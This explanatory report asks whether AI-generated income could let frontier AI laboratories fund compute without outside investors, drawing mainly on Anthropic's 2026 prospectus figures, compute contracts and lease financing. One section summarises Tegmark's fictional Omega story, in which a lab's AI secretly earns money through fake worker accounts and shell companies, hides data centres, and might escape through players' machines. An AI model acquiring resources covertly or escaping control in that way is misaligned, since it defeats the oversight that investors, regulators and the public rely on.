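# Could AI-generated income replace outside investment in frontier compute?

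## The question and how frontier compute is paid for

A frontier AI laboratory is a company, or a division of one, that trains AI models among the most capable in the world. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their largest cost is usually compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run their models, or cloud services that provide them. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, more than half of its operating expenses. Its revenue over the same period was $33.2 billion, but it still sought more money from the stock market in November.

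The money it raised there is outside investment, which people who do not run the laboratory supply in return for shares, notes or loans. Customers' payments do not count. The question is whether income earned by AI itself could replace outside investment. Today nearly all such income comes from selling access to models. A laboratory could also earn own-account income by using its AI itself, in trading or in business, instead of selling access. A laboratory is self-funding when it pays for compute from its own income and takes no new outside investment.

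### Five sources of money

Money for frontier compute can come from customers, shareholders, lenders, suppliers that build computing capacity and lease it out, or a parent company with profits from another business. Anthropic has no parent company but uses all the other sources. Its October 2026 prospectus (the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public) shows how it combines them.

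Many customers pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that a model reads or writes, and others pay a monthly subscription. The company doesn't have to repay this money, but earning it uses compute because every answer runs on chips. When businesses buy Claude through their Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts, the cloud company also keeps a fee. Such sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

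Shareholders buy part of a company. They have no right to repayment and hope for a share of later profits or a higher price when they sell. Only newly issued shares bring the company money. Buyers paid $81.3 billion in Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Some of those shares belonged to the co-founders, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* put the company's part at about $79.4 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the IPO, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). Anthropic therefore raised about $105 billion, more than three times its revenue for the previous nine months. This is a rough first estimate of what AI income would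 have to replace, though a company can spread such a sum over several years.

Lenders want their money back with interest, however the business does. Anthropic owed Amazon $6.2 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. It also had a $15 billion credit line from banks and could draw up to $77 billion in further convertible notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Larger sums come through deals in which Anthropic is not the borrower. A separate company set up for the deal borrows the money, buys chips and leases them to Anthropic, and the chipmaker Broadcom backs the loan. The first such deal raised $35 billion and a second was worth $63 billion, Hindustan Times reported.

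Suppliers do something similar when they build a data centre with their own money and rent it out. NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions* describes one case, Project Rainier, a network of data centres and custom chips that Amazon built for Anthropic. The supplier pays at the start and the laboratory pays over years, so the arrangement works much like a loan. A laboratory could therefore stop raising money itself and still depend on other companies' investors. Anthropic warned in its filing that some of its contracted capacity is at risk if its partners cannot raise the funds to buy the chips, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

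The same firms often play several of these roles. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and both rent computing power to it. Critics call such arrangements "circular deals" because the money goes back to the investor as payment for computing power. When that happens, the laboratory is in effect paying for part of its compute with shares.

The remaining source of funding is a parent company's profits. Google and Meta train their models inside businesses that earn most of their money from advertising, and xAI belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. But parent companies also raise outside money. Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI building programme, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and Hindustan Times reported that Meta was seeking as much as $95 billion.

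### A dollar's way through the accounts

An example of a small, invented laboratory makes the accounting terms easier to distinguish. An investor pays $100 for new shares. In January the laboratory spends $60 of that money on chips that will last four years. It uses the chips to train a model and then run it for customers, who pay $70 during the year. That year the laboratory also pays $30 to rent more chips in another company's data centre, and $20 for staff and everything else. Sales grow each month, reaching $10 in December.

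| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | What the laboratory earns from customers in a period | $70 |
| Capital expenditure | Money spent on assets that last for years, such as chips and data centres | $60 |
| Operating cash flow | Cash from customers minus cash paid to run the business, before capital expenditure | 70 − 30 − 20 = $20 |
| Free cash flow | Operating cash flow minus capital expenditure; when it is negative, its size is the cash burn | 20 − 60 = −$40 |
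| Operating profit | Revenue minus the year's running costs, with a yearly slice of the chips' price among them | 70 − 30 − 20 − 15 = $5 |
| Revenue per compute dollar | Revenue in a period divided by all spending on compute in that period, research included | 70 ÷ (60 + 30) = $0.78 |
| Run rate | Recent revenue multiplied up to a full year | 10 × 12 = $120 |

The laboratory made a profit of $5 in a year in which it used up $40 of the investor's money. The figures differ because accountants spread the $60 price of the chips over their four-year life, but the laboratory had to pay it all in January. An operating profit therefore does not prove that a laboratory can do without investors. This one would have needed $110 from customers to cover its spending that year from its own income.

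The run rate is also misleading because $120 looks like enough to cover the $110, but only $70 came in during the year. Anthropic's figures show the same gap. cash.ch's *Bewertung von KI-Firma Anthropic bei 183 Milliarden Dollar* (2025) reports that Anthropic's run rate rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion in August. Its revenue for all of 2025 was $4.6 billion. A run rate is a fair guide to the coming year only if sales hold up.

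A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease compute in future years, and the laboratory often has to pay whether or not it uses the compute. If the invented laboratory agrees to rent chips for $50 a year over the next five years, it has promised $250, but no row in the table above changes. Anthropic's compute commitments stood at about $900 billion in November 2026.

The other term is net loss, which counts everything, including changes in the value of what a company owes. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, while its operating loss was $1.26 billion. Most of the difference, $94.3 billion, arose because a rise in Anthropic's valuation made its convertible notes worth more to their holders. Accounting rules count that increase as a loss to the company, even though it paid out no cash. Net loss is therefore close to useless for working out who pays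 for compute.

### Size, timing and secrecy

To replace outside investment, AI income must first be large enough. Sales of AI services have to cover both the compute that serves customers and the compute that trains the next model. Trading income is limited by price impact, which occurs when a trader's own orders move the price against the trader, so a method that works with a million dollars may fail with a billion.

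Even a large enough income can arrive too late, because a laboratory orders chips and signs leases years before it has the customers who will pay for them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company would go bankrupt if growth came a year later than he had planned for, or if it was fivefold a year instead of tenfold. Investors currently cover the gap between spending and income. A self-funding laboratory would have to cover it from earlier income or grow more slowly.

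Secrecy is a separate matter from both. Income leaves traces with whoever pays it, and data centres are hard to hide because they are large and use a lot of power. Subscriptions sold to millions of people might pay for any amount of compute, but nobody could hide them. Income that is easier to hide might be too small to matter.

The answer matters because some people argue that dependence on investors restrains a laboratory's leaders, because they must keep outsiders willing to pay. There is some sign that leaders feel this dependence. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reported on a letter from OpenAI's lawyers and concluded that the company feared anything that would slow its fundraising.

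### Where the idea came from

In the spring of 2019, the technology journalist Connie Loizos asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on stage how his company planned to make money. Altman said that OpenAI had never had any revenue, had no current plans to make any and had no idea how it might one day do so. He said it had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, "we will ask it to figure out a way to generate an investment return". When the audience laughed, he told them that it was all right to laugh, but that he actually believed it would happen. The exchange is on video, and *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024) quotes it at length. Merchant thinks Altman was serious, and reads the answer as evidence that OpenAI had no business model and expected the technology to supply one.

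Altman was describing how OpenAI would repay investors, though people sometimes remember the remark as a plan to do without them. Investors would pay to build the system, and it would earn money only afterwards. At about that time, OpenAI was changing its legal form so that it could raise more from investors. In 2019 it wrote that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud compute, staff and supercomputers, and it set up a "capped-profit" company whose investors could earn a return up to a fixed limit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, a tiny sum compared with what OpenAI thought it would need, according to Vanian (2019) in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*.

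OpenAI instead earned revenue by selling subscriptions and access to its models. Altman said in 2023 that the company had taken four and a half years to launch a product and would be the most capital-intensive startup in Silicon Valley's history (Fortune). Its revenue in 2025 was more than $13 billion, and it was reportedly seeking another $100 billion from investors (Forbes India, *Sam Altman*).

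Two years before the remark, Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a fuller version of the idea that included the secrecy. His book *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a short story about an "Omega team", and Nautilus reprints the story as *The Last Invention of Man*. The Omegas are researchers inside a company whose other divisions bring in the money. They build Prometheus, an AI that is very good at programming other AI systems, and over one weekend they put it to work earning money.

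The Omegas start with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for small tasks such as transcribing recordings. Prometheus writes programs that do the tasks, the Omegas run them on computers rented from Amazon, and thousands of accounts in the names of fictitious people collect the wages. Each dollar of rent brings in more than two dollars, and customers pay after about eight hours. Tegmark gives the return as 9 percent an hour, which doubles the money in eight hours and multiplies it by eight in a day. Income stops growing at about $1 million a day, because the supply of tasks is running out and earning more would attract attention. That is enough to spare the team any "awkward cash requests to the chief financial officer", so the first investor the Omegas can do without is their own employer.

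The Omegas next consider the stock market but reject it, because new rules on derivatives have narrowed their options and they expect to make far more by selling their own products. Computer games look better, with a planned return of 3 percent an hour, but the team's security specialist objects that Prometheus might escape through software running on players' machines. They choose animated films and series instead, because people only watch them. The media company earns $10 million a day within a month of its launch and over $100 million a day after three months. Shell companies own it, invented film producers in remote towns appear to supply it, and spokespeople in Manhattan repeat the cover story. The Omegas then use more shell companies to build data centres around the world, and the people who run the sites believe they are managing an ordinary cloud business.

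Tegmark wrote the story to make readers think about where AI might lead, not to forecast anyone's accounts. Still, his largest figure for the media company no longer looks fantastic. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $184 million a day, all from open sales, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. The Omegas could spend freely on advertising because their films cost almost nothing to make. Tegmark never gives a price for the data centres.

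## The size and timing of the compute bill

The industry measures large data centres by the electricity they can draw. The largest AI sites can draw about one gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. The gigawatt is a convenient unit for working out the costs that AI-generated income would have to cover.

### The price of a gigawatt

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of an AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Epoch is a research organisation that estimates the size and cost of these data centres from satellite images and building permits. It estimates that $30 billion of the total goes on chips and other computing hardware, and $14 billion on land, construction, and electrical and cooling equipment. A similar breakdown by the brokerage Bernstein, reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually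 cost*, puts mechanical and electrical systems at close to a third of the total, with generators and turbines at about 6% and transformers at about 5%.

Chips and buildings last for different lengths of time, so their prices have to be converted into yearly costs before they can be compared with income. Epoch AI does this in a separate model of a one-gigawatt American data centre, multiplying the price of each item by a factor that depends on how long it lasts and what return its owners expect. Each dollar spent on servers becomes a cost of 24 cents a year, and each dollar spent on buildings becomes 13 cents. With running costs added, the total is about $8.5 billion a year.

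Electricity is a small part of the yearly cost. Epoch assumes that the servers use 71% of their full power on average, that the whole site uses 14% more than the servers do, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents. Those inputs give a power bill of roughly $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total. The useful life of the chips matters far more. If they last only three years, the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion, and if they last seven, it falls to $7 billion, a difference of ten times the power bill. Nobody yet knows whether the useful life of the chips now on order will be closer to three years or seven.

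The model also assumes that the site takes all its power from the grid. On-site generation would probably cost more to build, and some laboratories are already paying for it. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had agreed to $3.4 billion of commitments for gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not verify the deal.

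Renting compute costs more than Epoch's estimate for owning it. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, puts recent deals with the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda at about $16 million per megawatt a year, or $16 billion per gigawatt. The cloud companies' profit explains only part of the gap, because these deals are for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and Epoch's model uses an older generation. Still, $16 billion is the better guide to what a laboratory without its own data centres has to pay. At that price, renting about four gigawatts would take all of Anthropic's annualised revenue from the third quarter of 2026.

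### What Anthropic and OpenAI plan to spend

Anthropic's prospectus, as amended on 10 November 2026, lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the amounts due by date, and dividing each amount by the number of years it covers gives the yearly averages.

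| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | about $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | about $30 billion |

The contracts in the first row, which covers twelve months, come to nearly three times Anthropic's annualized compute spending from January to September 2026. The $105 billion that it raised in November would pay for about 15 months of these commitments. Commitments fall after 2030 because many of today's contracts will have run out and Anthropic has not yet signed replacements, so the fall doesn't mean that it expects to need less compute by then.

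The total also excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed dollar commitment, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Most of that is probably for Google-designed chips due between 2028 and 2031. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later.

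The table below lists the contract terms that bear on how much of this bill Anthropic could avoid if its income fell short. Most of the terms come from Tom's Hardware, which took them from the October prospectus. The newer amounts for Google and Microsoft, and the change to the Lambda deal, come from TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*. TPUs are AI chips that Google designs and Broadcom produces.

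| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Amount | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs on five-year leases | about $161.2 billion, before interest | No, except after a default |
| Google | TPUs in Google's cloud, to July 2033 | at least $121.3 billion | No, unless Google breaks the contract; Anthropic owes the minimum whatever it uses |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia chips, into 2029 | up to $120.5 billion | Yes, with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
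| Amazon | Amazon's cloud, including its Trainium chips, to April 2036 | at least $110 billion | No, unless Amazon breaks the contract; Anthropic owes the minimum whatever it uses |
| Microsoft | Nvidia chips in Microsoft's cloud, to May 2033 | $47.2 billion to $49.2 billion | No, unless Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Nvidia chips, into 2033 | up to $44.6 billion | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
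| Lambda | Nvidia chips, into 2034 | about $41.3 billion | Yes for $34.9 billion, because Lambda missed a deadline for leasing a site |
| AMD | AMD chips, from 2027 | probably over $20 billion, with no fixed sum | No, unless AMD breaks the contract |

These deals add up to less than $900.9 billion because Anthropic has others that it does not describe. Of the roughly $646 billion in the table with a stated amount, Anthropic can cancel about $155 billion at will or on short notice. It is bound to the other three-quarters unless a supplier fails. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported a similar share in September for an earlier, smaller set of contracts. By the company's own estimate, it could not cancel about 80% of them, or would have to pay whether or not it used the compute. The draft prospectus describes the Google terms this way: "If our actual spend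 falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

The SpaceXAI contract is the large exception. It began at $1.25 billion a month, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and will reach about $3.1 billion when SpaceXAI has delivered everything. Either side can give notice, so Anthropic could cut its costs by about $37 billion a year in three months. The drawback of this flexibility is that Anthropic could lose the same amount of compute just as quickly if SpaceXAI, which trains competing models, wanted the chips back.

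OpenAI has published no prospectus, so the best evidence for its bill is a presentation it prepared for a computing deal in July 2026, which the Financial Times obtained. It puts spending on compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion from 2026 to the end of 2030, an average of $171 billion a year. In February, OpenAI had given investors a target of about $600 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*), though the later figure may cover more kinds of spending. The $856 billion is not directly comparable with Anthropic's $900.9 billion, because OpenAI's figure is a five-year plan and Anthropic's is a total of signed contracts that run to 2045. The closest comparison is with the $451.6 billion that Anthropic already owes through the end of 2030. Anthropic will probably sign more contracts for those years, and OpenAI can still change its plan.

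The same presentation forecasts a cash burn of $278 billion over the five years, $27 billion less than OpenAI forecast in May. Stan explains that spending can go up while the burn goes down because OpenAI's partners finance much of the building. The burn figure therefore leaves out much of the outside money the plan needs.

### Ordering ahead of income

Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months before using it. New buildings can take longer: among the sites Epoch AI followed, reaching one gigawatt took between one year and 3.6 years from the start of construction. A laboratory therefore has to base its orders on the revenue it expects, and when revenue is growing fast, a modest error in the forecast growth rate makes the bill much too large or too small.

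Suppose a laboratory spends 50 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue, and its revenue is tripling every year. At that rate, revenue should be 5.2 times as large in 18 months, so the laboratory orders enough compute for its bill to grow by the same factor. Growth then slows to a doubling every year, so when the compute arrives 18 months later, revenue is only 2.8 times what it was. The laboratory now spends about 92 cents of every dollar of revenue on compute, which leaves 8 cents for everything else. It can't pay its staff without outside money, even though its revenue is still doubling every year.

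Anthropic owes the minimums whether or not it uses the machines, so if it had more capacity than it needed, it could only wait for demand to catch up or try to resell the excess. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that if he buys too little compute, customers go to competitors, and if he buys too much, revenue may not cover the contracts. He said that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, EconoTimes reports, which means he sees only about a one-in-ten chance of slower growth.

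That caution also costs money. Through the first half of 2026, demand exceeded the compute Anthropic had ordered, which helped its finances at first. Its revenue per compute dollar reached $2.08 in the second quarter, up from $0.40 at the start of 2025, a rise the company links to having bought the capacity 12 to 18 months earlier. But it then had to buy more at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the third-quarter loss came mainly from $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which costs "significantly more" than the same compute under a long contract, and from $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations.

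Anthropic warns investors that its margins may shrink as hardware arrives before the revenue it is meant to support. Microsoft's minimum began in November 2026, SpaceXAI expects to reach full delivery in December, and more Broadcom and AMD equipment arrives during 2027. The brokerage Ashika expects revenue per dollar of compute spending to fall in early 2027, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's $1.4 trillion IPO faces a $901 billion question*.

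### Who pays for rented compute

Renting seems to solve much of the problem of paying for compute before it produces income. Anthropic pays under its long contracts as the compute becomes available, so it doesn't have to spend $44 billion per gigawatt upfront. The supplier's shareholders and lenders provide that money instead and are repaid from the rent.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines the $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure that Anthropic announced in November 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then less than $9 billion. Epoch found nearly $50 billion of debt financing the project, none of it borrowed by Anthropic.

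The chips account for $34.5 billion. In the first of the two Broadcom-backed deals, investors led by funds run by the asset manager Apollo lend this amount to a leasing company, AI XPV Platform. The company buys more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Broadcom then covers the remaining losses of most of the lenders, up to a reported $29 billion.

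The lenders charged more for the riskier loan. The largest group lent $24 billion at 5.75% with Broadcom's guarantee. Another group lent $4.5 billion at 8.5%, partly because it has no guarantee and partly because it is last in line for repayment. Once the company has drawn all the money, interest on those two loans alone will be about $1.8 billion a year, which Anthropic will pay as part of the rent. The rent therefore includes a return for outside investors, even though they own no part of Anthropic and have lent it nothing.

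The buildings have their own lenders. Before construction began, five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and sublease them to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the lenders' loss if Fluidstack stops paying. The debt comes to about $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Together with the $34.5 billion for chips, that is close to Epoch's general estimate of $44 billion, which suggests that borrowed money covered most of the cost.

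The second Broadcom-backed deal, for $63 billion, covers chips and networking equipment, with deliveries from 2027. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing it. Broadcom could owe about $43 billion if Anthropic defaulted, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays a report by Fortune. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA warned that TPUs would be harder than Nvidia's chips to lease to someone else, because fewer customers can use them.

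Anthropic can pay part of its rent with borrowed money instead of customer revenue. Under a March 2026 agreement, it can issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom to cover its quarterly lease payments. That is about a quarter of the $161.2 billion in rent it owes on the Broadcom leases. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 15% below the market price.

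Epoch concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to hold back frontier compute in the near term. The evidence supports that conclusion, at least while Broadcom and Google are willing to support their customers' financing. But it shows that outside money is plentiful, not that AI income has replaced it. The suppliers are also stretching their own finances. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

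Even if a laboratory paid all its rent out of revenue, the lenders who finance its landlords would have to trust it to keep paying for five, ten or twenty years. To do without those lenders, it would have to buy the equipment outright. For the two Broadcom deals alone, that would mean paying about $97.5 billion as the equipment arrived, rather than over the terms of the leases. That is nearly as much as Anthropic raised in its record share sale in November.

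## Income from selling AI services

Anthropic and OpenAI are the two largest laboratories without a parent company, so their accounts are the best evidence of how much compute customers' payments can fund. Anthropic's figures are more reliable because they come from its prospectus, though those for 2026 are unaudited. OpenAI's come from documents it showed investors, which journalists later saw or heard about.

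### Anthropic's revenue and costs

The table gives Anthropic's results in billions of dollars, except for revenue per compute dollar, which is in dollars. The quarterly revenue and spending come mostly from *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches technology companies. The 2025 figures come from Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The 2024 figures are rough because they are based on Business Standard's statement that revenue then grew twelvefold in a year and compute spending threefold.

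| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per compute dollar | Operating result | Operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 0.4 | about 2.4 | about 0.16 | n/a | n/a |
| 2025 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 0.63 | −8.1 | −2.0 (January to September) |
| 2026, first quarter | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.40 | −1.7 | +3.9 for the first half |
| 2026, second quarter | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.08 | +1.0 | (in the line above) |
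| 2026, third quarter | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.72 | −0.6 | +2.7 |

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue rose $6.8 billion from the first quarter, while compute spending rose only about $2.2 billion. Anthropic had ordered most of its capacity when it expected far fewer customers, and it filled that capacity with work for paying customers.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose by another $5.4 billion, but this time compute spending rose by $4.3 billion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that total operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, and the profit turned into a loss of $567 million. Without a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. That charge used no cash, but the $5.0 billion of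 short-term compute did.

The $5.0 billion spent on short-term compute was just over half of the quarter's compute spending. Only the premium over long-term prices was avoidable, because Anthropic needed the machines to serve its customers and would have had to pay for them under any contract. The prospectus doesn't quantify "significantly more", but if short-term compute cost 50% more than long-term compute, the premium was about $1.7 billion for the quarter. Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near term, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. It hopes to replace it later with cheaper capacity from its own dedicated infrastructure, which it calls Anthropic Direct.

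Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating income, which leaves out the donation charges and the shares it gives employees as pay. Adjusted income rose from $2.2 billion in the second quarter to $2.5 billion in the third, but fell from 19% to 15% of revenue.

Operating cash flow looks better still. It was $6.6 billion over the first nine months of 2026, while Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.3 billion. Part of the gap comes from the same charges for share-based pay and donations, which totalled about $4.3 billion in the second and third quarters. Another part comes from interest. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that Anthropic earned more than $1 billion on its cash in the first half of the year. American accounting rules normally count interest received as operating cash flow.

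Interest income and pay in shares both depend on outside investors. The interest is earned on money that investors supplied, and employees accept shares in place of cash because they expect outsiders to buy those shares one day. A self-funding laboratory would not have that money to earn interest on, and would probably have to pay its staff more in cash. The $3.9 billion of operating cash flow in the first half therefore overstates what customers alone provided, by roughly a quarter for the interest and by a further amount for the shares.

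The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers Anthropic profitable, citing its second-quarter operating profit, adjusted income and operating cash flow. That is a fair reading of the current business. But in the third quarter, operations brought in $2.7 billion while cash and short-term investments rose by only about $0.2 billion, from $131.7 billion to $131.9 billion. The other $2.5 billion or so must have gone out in other ways, probably in part on equipment. This suggests that Anthropic's free cash flow was near zero. That is remarkable for a company whose revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier, but it leaves nothing for a much larger compute bill.

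### Serving customers and doing research

An AI laboratory uses some of its compute to answer customers' requests, which earns money the same day. It uses the rest to train new models and run experiments, which earns money only if the resulting models sell. Anthropic runs all its compute as a single shared resource and doesn't disclose the split, but its accounts show the cost of serving customers separately. Tom's Hardware used that figure to estimate how much went to training and experiments.

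In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving paying customers, at most 27% of its compute bill. Free access to Claude took at most another $0.6 billion. At least $5.9 billion, or two-thirds, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. A year earlier, serving customers took up to 44% of the bill.

Selling Claude is very profitable before counting the cost of developing it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers, and about 19 cents on marketing and on the fees that cloud companies keep when they resell Claude. That left 66 cents. Anthropic spent 36 cents on research compute and about 34 cents on salaries and everything else, so it lost 4 cents on each dollar of revenue.

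Anthropic could fund itself for a while by doing less research. But its revenue comes from models that are months old at most, and customers switch to competitors that have better models. thezvi attributes much of the slower growth in the third quarter to Anthropic's models having fallen behind in practical use before it released Opus 5.5 in September. If that is right, research spending is closer to a running cost than to an optional investment, and the 85 cents of each dollar left after serving customers overstate what the business can spare.

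The division also helps to explain why revenue per compute dollar rose from $0.40 at the start of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. One can split the ratio into two parts:

revenue per compute dollar = (revenue ÷ cost of serving customers) × (share of compute that serves customers)

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per dollar spent on serving customers | $1.14 | $6.84 |
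| Share of compute that serves customers, at most | 44% | 27% |
| Revenue per compute dollar | $0.50 | $1.82 |

The ratio improved only because its first part, revenue per dollar of serving costs, rose to six times its level a year earlier. The second part fell, which alone would have lowered the ratio by about two-fifths. Better software and chips must explain some of the rise in the first part, since they let each machine answer more requests. Scarcity probably explains some too, because Anthropic had more demand than its machines could serve and so had little reason to leave capacity idle or sell it cheaply.

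That second cause will weaken as new capacity arrives, and the ratio had already dropped to $1.72 in the third quarter. Prices are also falling. Nolan reports that price cuts and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. Anthropic says it charged less for its September models "while preserving our margins", because they are also cheaper to run. Whether it can keep doing that depends on its costs falling as fast as competitors cut their prices.

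Counting the full price of Claude sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as revenue inflates the ratio, because the cloud companies keep part of that price. Subtracting everything Anthropic spent on partner fees and marketing in the first half of 2026 lowers the ratio for those six months from $1.82 to about $1.47. The true figure, which subtracts only the fees, lies between the two.

### The net loss and the money in the bank

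About nine-tenths of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss is a non-cash charge on convertible notes and similar instruments, so the loss is weaker evidence against all this than it appears. For example, a lender might give a laboratory $100 for a note that the lender can swap for ten shares worth $10 each. If the share price later reaches $50, the note is worth $500, and the laboratory records a $400 loss because it owes something more valuable. When the lender makes the swap, the laboratory hands over ten new shares and no money. The other shareholders bear the loss because they now own a smaller part of the company.

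The loss is larger when Anthropic's valuation rises faster. According to Hindustan Times, such charges came to $34.3 billion in 2025, up from $5.4 billion the year before and only $1 billion in 2023. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic made its first operating profit but had a net loss of $66.3 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*.

Anthropic's bank balance better shows how much of its investors' money it has used. By the end of June 2026, it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used only about $9.4 billion on top of what customers had paid it. From the start of 2024 to June 2026, customers paid it roughly $21 billion, and its compute cost roughly $19 billion.

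By the end of 2025, Anthropic had spent almost $10 billion on compute over two years and earned about $5 billion. Most of the revenue that eventually covered its costs came in the next six months, from models it had trained with investors' money. The shortfall that investors covered was small by industry standards, but Anthropic could not have earned the later revenue without that money. The unspent investment was probably useful too, because suppliers are more willing to sign contracts worth tens of billions of dollars with a customer that has $130 billion in the bank.

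### Why Anthropic sold shares in November

Anthropic was covering most of its costs from sales and held more cash at the end of June than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. In November, it still carried out the largest share sale in history.

Anthropic's IPO raised more than the first reports suggested. The company sold 956 million shares at $83 each, for about $79.4 billion. The banks that managed the sale also used their full option to buy more shares from the company at the same price. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) reports that this raised Anthropic's proceeds to $91.6 billion, and that the co-founders received about $2 billion more for shares of their own.

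Anthropic also sold 313 million non-voting shares privately, for $26 billion, to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Nvidia alone was to buy $10 billion's worth, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. All seven buyers make chips or rent out machines that contain them, so they have a direct interest in Anthropic's compute spending. Altogether Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees, some $12 billion more than it had raised before the banks used their option.

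Together with the $131.9 billion Anthropic held at the end of September, that makes about $250 billion, which is more than three times what its compute contracts require over the following year and a little over half of what they require by the end of 2030. Anthropic therefore needed, or at least wanted, the new money for future contract payments, which grow faster than it can be sure its sales will, rather than for the compute it was using in November. Understanding AI estimates that Anthropic's revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year to earn back the cost of those contracts.

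Anthropic may have raised some of the money simply because investors were offering it. The day before it set the price, Anthropic proposed in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell 801 million of its own shares at between $70 and $78 each. At the middle of that range, it would have raised $59 billion. Investors then sought nearly seven times the number of shares available, and Anthropic sold more shares at a higher price. Its compute costs would not have changed by $20 billion overnight, so the size of the sale only loosely measures how much money the company needed.

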